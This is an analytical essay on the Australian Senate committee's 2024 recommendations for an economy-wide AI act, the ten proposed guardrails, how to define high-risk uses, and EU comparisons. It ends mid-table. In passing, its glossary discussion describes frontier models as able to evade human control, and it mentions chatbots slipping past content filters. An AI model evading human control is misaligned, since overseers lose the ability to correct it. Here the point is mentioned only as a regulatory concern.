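# The Australian Senate committee's 2024 case for an economy-wide AI act covering general-purpose models

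## The inquiry and the government proposal it answered

In November 2024, the Australian Senate's Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI) recommended that Australia pass a single law to regulate high-risk uses of AI across the economy. The committee wanted the law to define "high risk" through general tests of harm and to include an open list of examples. That list would name general-purpose AI models, the kind that run chatbots such as ChatGPT. These are the first three of the thirteen recommendations in the committee's *Final report* (2024). The committee was responding to a proposal that the government had released for comment two months earlier, and it took much of its vocabulary from that proposal.

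A Senate select committee is a temporary body that the Senate, the upper house of the federal Parliament, creates by resolution to examine a particular subject. It takes written submissions, questions witnesses in public and reports back. It cannot make law, and its recommendations do not bind the government. The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response to the AI committee's report on 1 April 2026, about sixteen months after the report's release. By August 2026, *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Clayton Utz, described a single economy-wide AI framework as ruled out.

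### The committee and its timetable

The Senate set up the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 26 March 2024. Its broad brief included bias and error in AI systems, threats to democracy, the growth of a local industry and environmental impact. Parliament created a separate body, the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, in August 2026. That committee delivered its final report in November, Dynamic Business reported in *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

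No party controlled the 2024 committee. According to the committee's *Members* page, Tony Sheldon of the governing Labor Party chaired it, and David Shoebridge of the Greens was deputy chair. The other four members were a second Labor senator (Lisa Darmanin, who replaced Fatima Payman in July 2024), James McGrath and Linda Reynolds of the conservative Coalition, and the independent David Pocock. McGrath and Reynolds dissented from the final report. In *Dissenting report*, they did not necessarily oppose an AI Act but would accept one only as a last resort. The recommendations therefore came from a majority that included both Labor senators, who were urging their own party's ministers to adopt this law.

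The committee's *Introduction and background* (2024) records 245 public submissions and six public hearings, five in Canberra and one in Sydney, held between 20 May and 11 September 2024. The committee's report was due on 19 September, but two days earlier the Senate extended the deadline to 26 November so that the committee could consider whether generative AI (AI that produces text, images or audio on request) had affected the United States election of 5 November. The committee published an interim report on AI and elections in October, and after the American vote it concluded that AI appeared not to have had much effect on the outcome.

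### What the government had already found

The government began consulting on AI regulation in mid-2023 and received 510 submissions in the first round. It published an interim response on 17 January 2024. According to the committee's chapter *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, the government conceded in that response that the existing framework "does not sufficiently address risks presented by AI". It singled out high-risk applications in otherwise legitimate settings and the most capable models. It also found that existing laws did not adequately prevent harm, and that the response to harm after it occurred needed more work.

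That admission was substantial but limited, since the government also said in the same document that many applications of AI need no regulatory response and that low-risk uses should continue largely unimpeded. It therefore committed to a risk-based approach, in which systems that could do more harm carry heavier legal duties. It did not say what kind of law would impose these duties. Mallesons' *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI*, a law firm's summary from the time, notes that the government would consult further before choosing between amending existing laws and some alternative.

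In February 2024 the industry minister appointed a temporary group of experts to advise on what AI should count as high risk, what duties should apply to it and how to impose them. In September the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a consultation document, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) (the proposals paper).

The department gave two reasons why existing laws fall short. Legislators drafted many of them on the assumption that a human takes the action or makes the decision, which leaves it unclear who is responsible for what an AI system does. Many of the laws also place obligations on the business that uses an AI model but not on the company that built it. The department wanted duties that apply before a product reaches anyone, much like those Australia already imposes for medicines and medical devices.

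### The ten guardrails

The proposals paper calls these duties guardrails. An organisation that develops or deploys high-risk AI would have to:

1. set up and publish an accountability process, with clear roles, governance policies and a plan for complying with the law;
2. run a risk management process that finds risks and reduces them, over the whole life of the system;
3. secure its systems and govern its data, which includes obtaining the data legally and disclosing where it came from;
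4. test a model before release and keep monitoring the system afterwards;
5. make sure that a person can understand the system and intervene, or at least review and reverse its decisions later;
6. tell people when AI makes or informs a decision about them and when they are dealing with an AI system, and do its best to make AI-generated content detectable;
7. give people who suffer from a system's decisions a way to complain and to contest them;
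8. share information along the supply chain, so that developers explain a model's data and limits to deployers, and deployers report serious failures back;
9. keep records from which outsiders can check compliance;
10. carry out a conformity assessment, meaning a check that it has met its obligations, before the system goes on the market and periodically after that.

Much depends on details that the department had not settled, most clearly who would carry out the conformity assessment. It could be the developer, a third party or a regulator, and a certificate that a company awards itself gives much less assurance than one from an outside examiner.

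The guardrails would bind two kinds of organisation. A developer designs, builds, trains, adapts or combines AI models and applications. A deployer supplies or uses an AI system to provide a product or service, either to customers or for internal use. One company can be both. End users, the people who use the service or are affected by it, would have no new duties, although existing law still applies to them.

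The department wanted each duty to fall on whoever is in a position to carry it out. A company that deploys a model run remotely by its developer cannot inspect the training data or change how the model works, so the developer has to deal with the risks that arise there. A deployer can alter an openly released model, so it could reasonably take on more of the responsibility. Among other questions, the department asked the public how much a deployer may change a model before the law should treat it as a developer.

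The guardrails would apply only to high-risk AI. The proposals paper divides this into two categories, systems whose known or foreseeable uses could do serious harm and advanced general-purpose models whose uses nobody can fully foresee.

### Three ways to make them law

The department offered three options for turning the same ten guardrails into law. The options differ in which laws would contain the duties and who would enforce them. The differences are easier to see with one of the department's examples of high-risk AI, an automated service that scans CVs and decides whether an applicant is suitable for a job.

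**Option 1, the domain-specific approach**, would write the guardrails into existing laws one at a time. Each government agency would review the legislation it administers and fill the gaps, and existing regulators would enforce the changes with their current powers. For the CV scanner, the outcome would depend on whether the agencies in charge of, say, discrimination or workplace law chose to act, and on whether those laws can reach the software company as well as the employer. Duties could apply before a product is on the market only where the existing regime allows it. The department likened this option to the approach of Rishi Sunak's government in Britain, which set out general principles and left existing regulators to apply them.

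**Option 2, the framework approach**, would have Parliament pass a new Act with a single definition of the guardrails and of the threshold for applying them. The Act's provisions would bind someone only once Parliament amended another law to refer to them. The regulator responsible for that other law would then enforce them, using that law's penalties. The CV scanner would meet the Act's definition of high risk, but its maker might still have no obligations under the guardrails until Parliament changed the relevant workplace or discrimination statute.

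**Option 3, the whole-of-economy approach**, is a new AI Act with enforceable duties of its own. Parliament could write it to cover developers directly, and an independent AI regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers, would oversee it. The CV scanner's developer and the employer using it would both have obligations as soon as the Act applied to them. Existing laws would stay in place, and could apply instead of the new Act where they already achieved the same thing as the guardrails. The department mentioned medical devices as a possible example.

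The committee uses "whole-of-economy approach" to mean Option 3, a standalone AI Act, but the department sometimes also uses the phrase for Option 2, since that option's definitions would be common to every sector.

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, is the foreign law that comes up most in this debate. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and sets specific legal requirements for high-risk uses, such as tools that rank job applicants. It leaves most other uses largely unregulated, and general-purpose models have separate rules. The department took a good deal from the European Act when it wrote the guardrails, but it modelled Option 3 more closely on a Canadian bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, because that bill made more allowance for existing laws.

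Consultation on the proposals paper ran from 5 September to 4 October 2024, and the government had published 275 submissions by 17 October, according to *Taking responsibility*, a note from the law firm MinterEllison (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis 2024). The timing affects how much weight the committee's evidence can carry, because five of its six hearings took place before the consultation opened and most of its witnesses had no set of options to respond to. Many still said whether they wanted a European-style law or would rather adapt existing ones. The committee relied on the proposals paper and submissions to the government's consultation for views on Options 1, 2 and 3 as the department had framed them. The extension to November, which the Senate granted because of an American election, gave the committee time to do this.

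### What the committee recommended

In Recommendation 1, the committee asked the government for "new, whole-of-economy, dedicated legislation to regulate high-risk uses of AI", with Option 3 as the model. In Recommendation 2, it called for "a principles-based approach to defining high-risk AI uses", which applies general tests of harm case by case, supplemented by a "non-exhaustive list" of defined uses. Recommendation 3 is that this list "explicitly includes general-purpose AI models, such as large language models (LLMs)". The other ten recommendations cover support for Australian AI capability, AI at work, copyright and payment for creative workers, automated decision-making, and the growth of AI infrastructure.

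Recommendation 3 fits awkwardly with Recommendation 2, which lists uses. A general-purpose model is a technology that people can put to many uses, some of them trivial, rather than a use in itself. The department had avoided this problem by giving such models their own category.

The committee defined general-purpose AI systems as those with "a wide range of possible uses, both intended and unintended by the developers". It treated "foundation model" as another name for them, because developers build more specialised products on top. A single language-processing system might underlie a chatbot, an advertising generator and a translation service. The definition is serviceable, but its examples are uneven and include AlphaStar, which Google DeepMind built to play one video game.

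In its glossary, the committee defines a large language model as a program that applies machine learning to large sets of data and "specialises in the recognition and generation of human-like text". Large language models are the committee's main example of general-purpose models, and the only example it names in Recommendation 3.

The glossary also defines a narrower term, frontier AI models, as general-purpose systems with "capabilities that could severely threaten public safety and global security", such as the ability to help design chemical weapons, to exploit weaknesses in safety-critical software or to evade human control. The committee used the broader term in its recommendation. That term depends on a model's range of uses rather than its danger, so on its face the recommendation covers a modest language model that drafts emails as well as the most powerful systems in the world.

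## One AI law for the whole economy

The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence found broad support for regulating AI according to risk, with low-risk uses left mostly alone, but its witnesses disagreed about where to put the rules. The committee rejected Option 1, which would write the guardrails into existing laws one at a time. It saw merit in both Option 2 (a framework Act that other laws would have to adopt) and Option 3 (a standalone AI Act), and chose Option 3.

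The committee argued for a single Act in four paragraphs of its final report. It said that high-risk uses of AI threaten people on such a scale, and in so many areas of life, that the response has to be comprehensive. If agencies adapted their own laws separately, the result would be siloed and inconsistent, and some rights would "fall through the cracks" while Parliament attended to the areas it thought most urgent. Parliament would also have to keep revising many different statutes because AI changes quickly. A single Act would avoid these problems, still allow amendments to particular laws where warranted, and fit what other countries were doing or planning. The committee admitted that an Act might duplicate existing law, but it thought the benefits were greater.

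The breadth of the threat does little by itself to show that Australia needs an economy-wide AI act. Australia already has economy-wide laws on privacy, consumer protection and discrimination, each of which deals with one kind of harm whatever technology causes it. A further law makes sense if AI causes harm that these laws do not cover. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources pointed out that the same AI system may pose very little risk in one sector and a high risk in another. That is a good reason to regulate particular uses, as the committee wanted, but also a reason to rely on regulators who know a particular sector well.

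Even an economy-wide Act would bind only high-risk uses of AI. In their additional comments, the Australian Greens argued that the focus on high-risk AI left more mainstream uses without adequate consideration, and they regretted that the committee had not recommended an overarching strategy. They proposed consultation on a national AI strategy, but such a strategy would not impose legal duties.

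### Gaps between existing laws

The argument depends mainly on the premise about gaps, which is easier to judge with an example. Suppose a bank buys an AI tool from a software company and uses it to score loan applicants. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates consumer credit, considers AI credit scoring high-risk because it may discriminate unfairly and shut people out of credit.

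The bank already has many duties, and ASIC's *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), the regulator's submission to the department, lists several that overlap with the guardrails. A licensed lender must do everything necessary to provide its services "efficiently, honestly and fairly". It must have processes for accountability and risk management, handle complaints to a standard ASIC approves, and belong to an external dispute scheme, the Australian Financial Complaints Authority. It also stays responsible for functions it outsources. The software company does not lend money, and a law written for licensed lenders may not apply to it.

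| | The bank | The software company | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Option 1** | Takes on whichever guardrails the government adds to credit law | Has duties only if credit law can reach it | ASIC |
| **Option 2** | Takes on the commonly defined guardrails once Parliament amends credit law to refer to them | Has duties only if credit law can reach it | ASIC |
| **Option 3** | Has duties under the AI Act, unless credit law already achieves the same thing | Has duties under the AI Act before it sells the tool | An AI regulator, alongside ASIC |

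The choice of option mainly affects how soon the bank's duties begin and how closely they match those in other industries, but it could determine whether the software company has any duties at all. If the company sells much the same scoring model to landlords and insurers, Option 1 could also subject each group of customers to different definitions and thresholds. Option 2 would standardise the definitions, but the department acknowledged that framework legislation might still fail to cover developers, because its reach is limited to that of the laws that adopt it.

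This is the best argument for Option 3 over Option 2, but the committee hardly made it. The committee's four paragraphs do not mention developers, and most of what it wrote about silos and inconsistency is an argument against Option 1 only.

ASIC preferred Options 1 and 2, which would keep each regulator's responsibilities clear, and thought Option 2 more likely to produce a consistent baseline across the economy. But it recognised that existing law might leave gaps in coverage or jurisdiction along the AI supply chain, and that a standalone Act with its own regulator "would likely cure these limitations". This concession deserves some weight because ASIC would have to share jurisdiction with the new regulator. ASIC also noted that many developers are based overseas. Even under Option 3, Parliament would have to decide whether the Act applies to them.

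### Who thought existing law was enough

Several participants in the inquiry doubted that Australia needed an AI Act. The public broadcaster SBS said standalone legislation was "not necessarily required" because relevant frameworks already existed and a new law would add unnecessary layers. The Financial Services Council, which represents investment and superannuation companies, opposed burdening the AI industry with red tape where industry-specific rules already reduce the risks. The Governance Institute of Australia, a professional body, said the government could adapt existing corporations, privacy and consumer law, and asked it to review how well these laws work. DIGI, a digital industry association whose members include Google and Meta, wanted the government to consider clarifying and strengthening existing law first.

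Lorraine Finlay, the Human Rights Commissioner, told the committee that discrimination law already covers new technology because its general principles do not change. She argued that the government should therefore first use and adapt existing laws, then identify any gaps that AI has opened and regulate those specifically. This approach leaves room for an AI law at the end.

All of these arguments are about whether existing law leaves gaps. They are persuasive for organisations like the bank, which already answers to a regulator for how it treats its customers, but less so for the software company. In the passages the committee quoted, none of the five explained how existing law would make a developer test a product before selling it.

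The committee wrote that arguments for adapting existing laws came "particularly from the big tech companies developing general purpose AI models". But only one of the five objectors it named, DIGI, speaks for such companies, and the committee cited none of the companies directly on this point. It may have been thinking of their submissions to the government's consultation, which it also drew on. The other objectors included a public broadcaster and a human rights commissioner, who have no obvious stake in sparing Google from regulation, and the committee's remark makes their objections easier to dismiss than they should be.

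The government's January 2024 interim response, which the committee also quoted, describes the divide more fairly. Industry groups generally preferred to strengthen existing laws, while consumer groups and academics were more likely to want new ones. The responses to the proposals paper look similar. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission—AI guardrails in high-risk settings* (2024) recommends Option 3. The think tank Per Capita's *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) does too, with an AI Commissioner to regulate under the new Act. In finance, the workers' union backed the committee's call for whole-of-economy legislation, according to FST Media's *FSU backs Senate Committee’s key AI enforcement recommendations*, while the Financial Services Council worried about red tape.

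The Coalition senators, McGrath and Reynolds, took up the industry objections, citing the Financial Services Council, the Governance Institute and DIGI. They concluded that Parliament should pass an AI Act only to fill gaps that it could not fill by amending existing laws. They argued that an Act would "invariably infringe on private sector productivity" at a time when productivity was barely growing, but they did not estimate that cost. The figure they used elsewhere in the dissent, up to $115 billion a year, is a forecast of what AI could add to the economy and does not measure the cost of an Act.

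Their test is also harder to apply than it sounds. Parliament can amend almost any federal law to cover almost anyone, so amendments may literally be able to fill every gap. In practice, if it doesn't make sense to put duties for software developers separately into credit, tenancy and insurance law, the "last resort" may be needed fairly early.

The two senators were just as critical of delay, calling the government's inaction since January 2024 "a disgrace". But they set no date for finishing the amendments or reconsidering the case for an Act.

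### Upkeep and duplication

The committee's point about constant revision supports Option 2 nearly as well as Option 3, because under either, Parliament could define high-risk AI in one place and change the definition there. Option 3 would be easier to start, since the department expected a framework Act to require agencies to agree on a common timetable for reform. A single statute could also become outdated. The Kingston AI Group told the committee that it preferred a national audit body, able to adjust as the technology changed, to "a static legislated set of requirements".

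An Act also would not end the need to amend other laws. The committee wanted changes to workplace law and had already called for specific rules on AI in elections. This is consistent with its position, since one law can set minimum duties while others deal with particular problems, but Parliament would have to maintain both the Act and the amendments.

Duplication is the more serious difficulty. Our bank could have to keep two sets of risk records and run two complaints processes for the same loan decision. ASIC warned that another regulator would make it harder for organisations to work out which rules apply, for existing regulators to know where their responsibilities end, and for consumers to know where to seek redress. The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), had the same concern. Its *DISR proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails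 for AI in high-risk settings* favours a framework approach because an AI-specific regulator could create "regulatory duplication and confusion". In a joint submission through their forum, DP-REG, four federal regulators with an interest in digital platforms wrote that a framework would succeed only if it had common definitions and left expert regulators to enforce the guardrails in their own fields (DP-REG, 2024).

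The problem regulators describe is real, though they also have an interest in keeping their own responsibilities. The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry pointed the committee to Europe, where the AI Act overlaps with the EU's data protection law and could impose overly complex and duplicated requirements on businesses.

The department proposed exempting areas where existing law already has the same effect, once agencies had mapped the overlaps. In the loan example, the bank might handle complaints under credit law alone, while the software company would have to comply with the AI Act. This looks workable, but someone would have to compare the two regimes duty by duty, and a broad exemption for "finance" could exempt the software company as well as the bank. The committee asked only that the drafting "seek to minimise this risk". On the evidence the committee had, duplication is a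 stronger reason to write the exemptions carefully than to give up on covering developers.

### What happened to the foreign models

The committee expected an Australian Act to fit the "approaches or intended approaches" of the EU, Canada, the UK and the US, including Colorado. Two of these comparisons were doubtful from the start. Britain had relied on its existing regulators, and the law its new government announced in July 2024 was to cover developers of the most powerful models, which is much narrower than regulating high-risk uses in every sector. In the US, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 consisted largely of guidelines, and the committee itself distinguished it from European-style enforcement.

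Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, the main model for Option 3, was a better match. The bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's order the same month. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in May 2024, but in August 2025 it postponed the start from February to June 2026. The British government had not introduced its bill by the end of 2025.

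The EU's law remains in place, but with a later timetable. Its duties for listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. In the newsletter *EU's draft high-risk AI guidelines*, p4sc4l expects little hard enforcement in the short term because of the delay. But p4sc4l advises companies to take the Commission's draft guidance on these rules seriously now, because their present decisions about design and marketing will affect their liability later.

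This premise has weakened considerably since November 2024, though it still has some support. The EU has delayed its duties without abandoning them, and South Korea, which the committee discussed elsewhere in its report, brought a general AI law into force in January 2026. But an argument from consistency with other countries can reverse if those countries change course. The Australian Institute of Company Directors had told the committee that the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended against rules stricter than those overseas or inconsistent with them. Fewer foreign AI Acts would make an Australian one harder to defend on that test, although the software company would still be just as hard to reach through credit law.

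### The government's answer

The Productivity Commission returned to the question in an interim report in August 2025. It recommended that the government pause work on the mandatory guardrails until it had finished reviewing the gaps in existing law, and that it treat AI-specific regulation as a last resort. The Coalition senators had proposed something similar the previous November, and Finlay had suggested a similar order of work before that.

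The government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. The plan's three goals are to capture the economic opportunity, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. On safety, the government said it would continue to review and adapt its laws and would set up an AI Safety Institute.

The formal reply to the committee, tabled on 1 April 2026, follows the same course. The Australian Government answered the first three recommendations jointly with four others from the final report, three from the interim report and two from Senator David Pocock, and did not accept or reject any of them individually. By contrast, the same document records that the government had accepted two recommendations of the royal commission into Robodebt, its failed automated debt-recovery scheme. On AI regulation, the government wrote that established laws "remain the foundation" for dealing with the risks.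 The joint answer mentions neither the guardrails nor any of the three options, so the government did not commit even to Option 1, under which agencies would have added the guardrails to their own laws.

The AI Safety Institute receives $29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, and $7.9 million a year from 2029–30. It will test the most capable models, advise ministers and regulators on keeping the law up to date, and work with similar bodies abroad. It "will not be a regulator", so it can tell ASIC about a dangerous model but cannot order the developer to fix it.

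Pocock (2024), in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, backed all of the committee's recommendations but wanted some to "go further, faster". He called for legislation on the guardrails in the next sitting period and for a national AI safety centre in the next federal budget. Australia now has a body much like the centre he proposed, but the government has not introduced the guardrails legislation.

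The reply is hard to reconcile with the government's admission in January 2024 that existing laws fell short. The government also said then that the speed and scale of AI make some harms irreversible, so an AI-specific response might be needed. In April 2026 it wrote that Australia "has strong protections in place to address many risks". That may well be true, but the government did not withdraw its earlier finding or explain which legal changes had fixed the shortcomings. Several of the measures it listed are commitments or reviews still in progress, such as a promised duty of care for online services. Others deal with particular abuses, such as sexual images made with AI.

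One change does affect the bank. From 10 December 2026, the Privacy Act will require organisations to state in their privacy policies how they use personal information in substantially automated decisions that affect people's rights or interests. An applicant who reads the bank's policy could learn that software plays a part in loan decisions. Few people will read it, though. The committee cited a study that found the average Australian would need 46 hours a month to read every privacy policy they encounter. Nothing on the government's list requires the software company to check before sale whether the tool discriminates unfairly between applicants.

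## Defining high risk by principles and examples

An Act that binds only high-risk uses of AI has to define those uses. Parliament could state general principles, such as a risk of serious harm to someone's health, and leave people to apply them to each product. It could instead list the uses that count, such as sorting job applications, and exclude all others. Or it could do both, using principles to set the scope and a list to give examples.

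In Recommendation 2, the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence called for high-risk uses to be defined by principles plus a non-exhaustive list. The committee reasoned that a list alone might be too prescriptive and accidentally omit high-risk uses, particularly since the technology moves quickly, while principles alone might leave people uncertain. It noted that the Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, and the Tech Council of Australia, an industry body, had both supported this approach in the government's consultation. It did not give their reasons, so their support shows little more than that the approach is acceptable to quite different interests.

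The Department of Industry, Science and Resources worried instead that lists might cover too much. Even in a sensitive field like employment, plenty of software does nothing important. Combining principles with a list helps with the committee's concern, because the principles can cover uses that nobody thought to list. It doesn't resolve the department's concern, because a harmless product that fits a listed description still counts as high risk unless the law also provides a way to exempt it.

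### The proposed principles

Under the department's proposal, anyone deciding whether a use of AI is high-risk would have to consider the risk of:

- (a) unjustified harm to a person's rights under Australian human rights law or Australia's international obligations;
- (b) harm to a person's physical or mental health or safety;
- (c) adverse legal effects, defamation or similarly significant effects on a person;
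- (d) harm to groups of people, or to the collective rights of cultural groups;
- (e) harm to the wider economy, society, the environment or the rule of law;

and also (f), the severity and extent of all these harms.

Principle (a) refers to international obligations because Australia has no federal charter of rights. The word "unjustified" allows interference that is proportionate to a legitimate aim, such as public safety. For principle (b), the department gave the example of an AI-driven device that overestimated blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, who then received too little treatment. Principle (c) matters most where people cannot opt out of a system or where the system controls their access to something essential, like housing or finance. The department wanted principle (d) to protect First Nations people and other marginalised groups, and principle (e) to cover problems such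 as election disinformation and mass scams.

Principle (f), on the severity and extent of harm, mostly determines which systems count as high risk. Almost any software could harm somebody slightly, so the other five principles would exclude very little by themselves. To judge severity and extent, an organisation could consider who would be harmed, how many people would be affected and how badly, how likely the harm is, and how well any safeguards work.

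The department did not set a threshold, though. It wanted organisations to weigh the principles as a whole, which leaves open how a small chance of a death compares with a near-certain nuisance for a million people. Organisations would also assess themselves, so a company would decide, at least initially, whether it had to bear the cost of complying with the guardrails. Counting safeguards in the assessment makes this worse, because a developer could conclude that its product is low-risk due to precautions it has taken voluntarily, and then have no duty under the guardrails to keep them.

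### Four cases

A tool that ranks job applicants is a clear example of high-risk AI. The department classed a CV scanner as high-risk because a system that decides who is suitable for a job affects access to work and could discriminate. Software that only ranks applicants can still affect access to work, even when a recruiter makes the decision. If the recruiter reads only the top twenty of a thousand applications, the software has in effect rejected everyone else.

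A spam filter is clearly not high risk. It might hide an invitation to an interview, but this is rare, and the recipient can check the junk folder. Similar software could be high risk if a government agency used it to discard appeals against benefit decisions, because that use has much more at stake.

A companion chatbot, which acts as a friend in an ongoing conversation, is harder to classify when its users are children. Principle (b) clearly applies, since bad advice or emotional dependence could damage a child's mental health. The department also gave harmful chatbot responses as an example under principle (e). Principle (c) barely applies, because the chatbot doesn't grant or refuse anyone anything. The rest of the assessment depends on the likelihood of harm and the safeguards in place. A developer could cite its age checks and content filters, while a parent could cite the one conversation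 about self-harm that got past them. This is probably a high-risk use, because the possible harm is severe and children are poorly placed to recognise it. But a developer could disagree in good faith, and the department's worked examples, which cover workplaces and facial recognition, wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

Software that monitors workers' keystrokes divided the inquiry. The department said that AI might be high-risk if it evaluates workers for consequential decisions about their jobs, for instance by monitoring activity at a computer. On that approach, software that analyses typing patterns is much more likely to count as high-risk if it ranks staff for redundancy than if it detects intruders on the network. The committee's chapter on work, *Impacts of AI on industry, business and workers* (2024), quotes the Victorian Trades Hall Council, a union body, which called AI-driven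 workplace surveillance "dehumanising, invasive and incompatible with fundamental rights" and linked it to overwork, stress and burnout. The committee broadly agreed, and thought principle (b) would allow an assessment of the effects on workers' mental health. McGrath and Reynolds, the Coalition senators, rejected the council's description and thought several submitters had defined workplace risk too broadly.

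### AI and rights at work

In Recommendation 5, the committee asked for a definition of high-risk AI that clearly covers any use affecting people's rights at work. This would largely settle whether keystroke monitoring counts as high risk. The committee wanted this coverage whether the government adopted principles or a list, although Recommendation 2 had already asked for both. Its main reason was that employers have more bargaining power than workers and know more about how AI influences workers' working lives.

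The committee also disagreed with the department's view that AI that pre-fills payroll information from attendance data is unlikely to be high-risk. It found this view concerning because a mistake could leave someone badly underpaid, and it warned against trying to "pick and choose" among workplace uses. Underpayment can be serious, but the purpose of a high-risk test is to separate some uses from others. Rights at work include pay, leave and rest breaks, so on the committee's reasoning nearly every system that an employer uses to manage staff could qualify. Recommendation 5 has no equivalent of principle (f) to limit that scope.

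McGrath and Reynolds opposed the recommendation because they did not accept that all uses of AI by "people at work" need to count as high-risk. They argued that the red tape would reduce the productivity benefits of AI or water down the requirements for truly dangerous uses. Their first objection misdescribes the proposal, which covers AI that affects workers' rights, not all AI that workers use. An accountant who asks a chatbot to tidy up a spreadsheet would not normally be covered. The point about watering down requirements is better, as the payroll tool illustrates. A narrower recommendation, covering AI that significantly affects pay, hours, discipline or dismissal, would address much of the objection and still include software that ranks staff by their typing.

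### Whether the list is redundant

The two senators objected to Recommendation 2 more generally, arguing that a list of high-risk uses is redundant if the principles are robust enough to capture every use on it. They also complained, fairly, that the committee had not discussed the recommendation in much detail.

This argument is correct about coverage, at least if everything on the list would meet the principles anyway. But the committee wanted the list because principles alone may create uncertainty, and a principle can cover a case without making the answer obvious. The senators' own dissent shows this, since they and the Victorian Trades Hall Council could both apply principle (b) to keystroke monitoring and reach opposite conclusions. Tougher principles would not necessarily resolve that disagreement. If the use were a listed example, the developer would know whether its product was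 high risk. This is especially important because many of the guardrails apply before a product is on the market, when no court or regulator is likely to have considered it. Examples also help with unlisted products, since a developer can ask whether its own is more like the CV scanner or the payroll tool.

The certainty a list provides depends on its legal effect. Suppose Parliament lists software that evaluates workers by their keystrokes. If the listing is conclusive, the developer must follow the guardrails and cannot argue that its product is harmless. If the listing creates a presumption, the developer can make that argument but has to produce the evidence. If the examples are only a guide, a regulator still has to show that the product meets the principles, although the listing strengthens its case.

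The committee did not say which of these it wanted. Recommendation 2 refers to "explicitly defined high-risk AI uses", which sounds conclusive, but in the reasoning just before it the committee calls them "examples", which need not be conclusive. The department had also left the matter open, suggesting that the government could put a list in an Act or use the same cases to inform guidance. The government has not introduced a bill that would settle the question.

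This omission is serious because the answer to the redundancy objection depends on how binding the list is. A list that is only a guide adds some clarity, but official guidance could do the same outside the Act. A conclusive list gives the most certainty, but it would also catch the harmless products that worried the department. A presumption seems to fit the committee's aims best, because it would give most developers an early answer and still allow exceptions.

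### Europe's closed list

The EU AI Act has a similar exemption, but its list is closed. The Act's classification rules, on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, make an AI system high-risk by either of two routes. The first covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where EU law requires an outside body to check the product before sale. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III.

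Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only the uses listed within each area count. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list as exhaustive. For example, it includes systems that score the creditworthiness of individuals but not those that assess only companies.

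A listed system can still escape under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also do one of four limited things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of something a person has already done;
- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

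A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. The provider, usually the developer, decides whether its system qualifies, but it must document its reasons before release, register the system and give the documentation to the authorities on request. This is more demanding than the self-assessment the Australian department described, because the provider must keep a record that a regulator can check.

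The Commission's draft draws fine distinctions in recruitment. Software that only writes a job description from a human recruiter's requirements is exempt, but it is high-risk if it also chooses the qualifications applicants need. A tool that scores and ranks applicants is high-risk even when recruiters can override it, because human review does not change the tool's purpose. Annex III also lists AI for monitoring and evaluating people's performance and behaviour at work, which would cover the keystroke software that ranks staff. The Commission would exclude everyday management decisions, such as seating arrangements, unless they materially alter a worker's rights. Recommendation 5 could benefit from a similar limit. Even if Annex III covered the payroll tool, it would probably not be high-risk, because it performs a narrow procedural task.

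A closed list still leaves uncertainty. The Commission's draft guidance on Annex III alone runs to almost 150 pages, for rules that now apply from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*. The guidance treats some of the wording on recruitment as non-exhaustive examples, so this part of the European list works a little like the committee's design, except that the examples cannot extend the law beyond recruitment.

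That difference determines whether the companion chatbot counts as high-risk. None of the eight areas in Annex III covers companionship or children's mental health, so an app that chats with a child by text would ordinarily fall outside the high-risk rules, however strong the evidence of harm. It might be covered if it inferred the child's emotions from their voice or face, because Annex III includes emotion recognition based on biometric data. Putting the chatbot in a doll could also make it high-risk, if EU law required an outside body to check the toy. Neither feature has much to do with whether the conversation is harmful. The app would still have to comply with other parts of the Act, including a duty to make clear that the user is talking to a machine and a ban on certain manipulative practices.

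The European Commission can add uses to Annex III without new legislation by adopting a delegated act, which the European Parliament or the member states can block. Each new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and be at least as risky as the uses already listed. The Commission could probably add a chatbot that tutors children, under education. A chatbot that only offers children companionship would be difficult to fit into any of the areas, and creating a ninth would mean amending the Act.

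Under the committee's approach, the principles would apply to the chatbot even though it is not on the list, so a regulator could treat it as high-risk without a change in the law. However, its developer might not know before release whether it counts as high-risk, whereas a European developer of the text-only app has a fairly clear answer. Parliament could remove that doubt by listing companion chatbots for children as an example. The committee did not say whether later additions would need another Act or whether a minister could make them. The Canadian bill that the department used as a model would have let the federal cabinet add, change or remove categories. A similar power would suit the committee's purpose, since a list that only Parliament can update would soon omit the newest products, whose developers need examples most.

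## Treating general-purpose models as high-risk

In Recommendation 3, the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence asked the government to name general-purpose models on the list of high-risk uses, regardless of what people build with them. The committee wanted the law to cover the companies that train these models as well. A companion chatbot for children may run on the same language model as a tool for drafting letters or writing software. If the law covered only the chatbot, the company that trained the model might have no duties under it.

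The committee gave seven reasons for treating general-purpose models as high-risk, all in a single paragraph. Some are about the risk a model poses, and others are about how AI companies behave. The government's proposed guardrails would address some of these problems much more than others.

| The committee's reason | What it concerns | What the guardrails could do |
|---|---|---|
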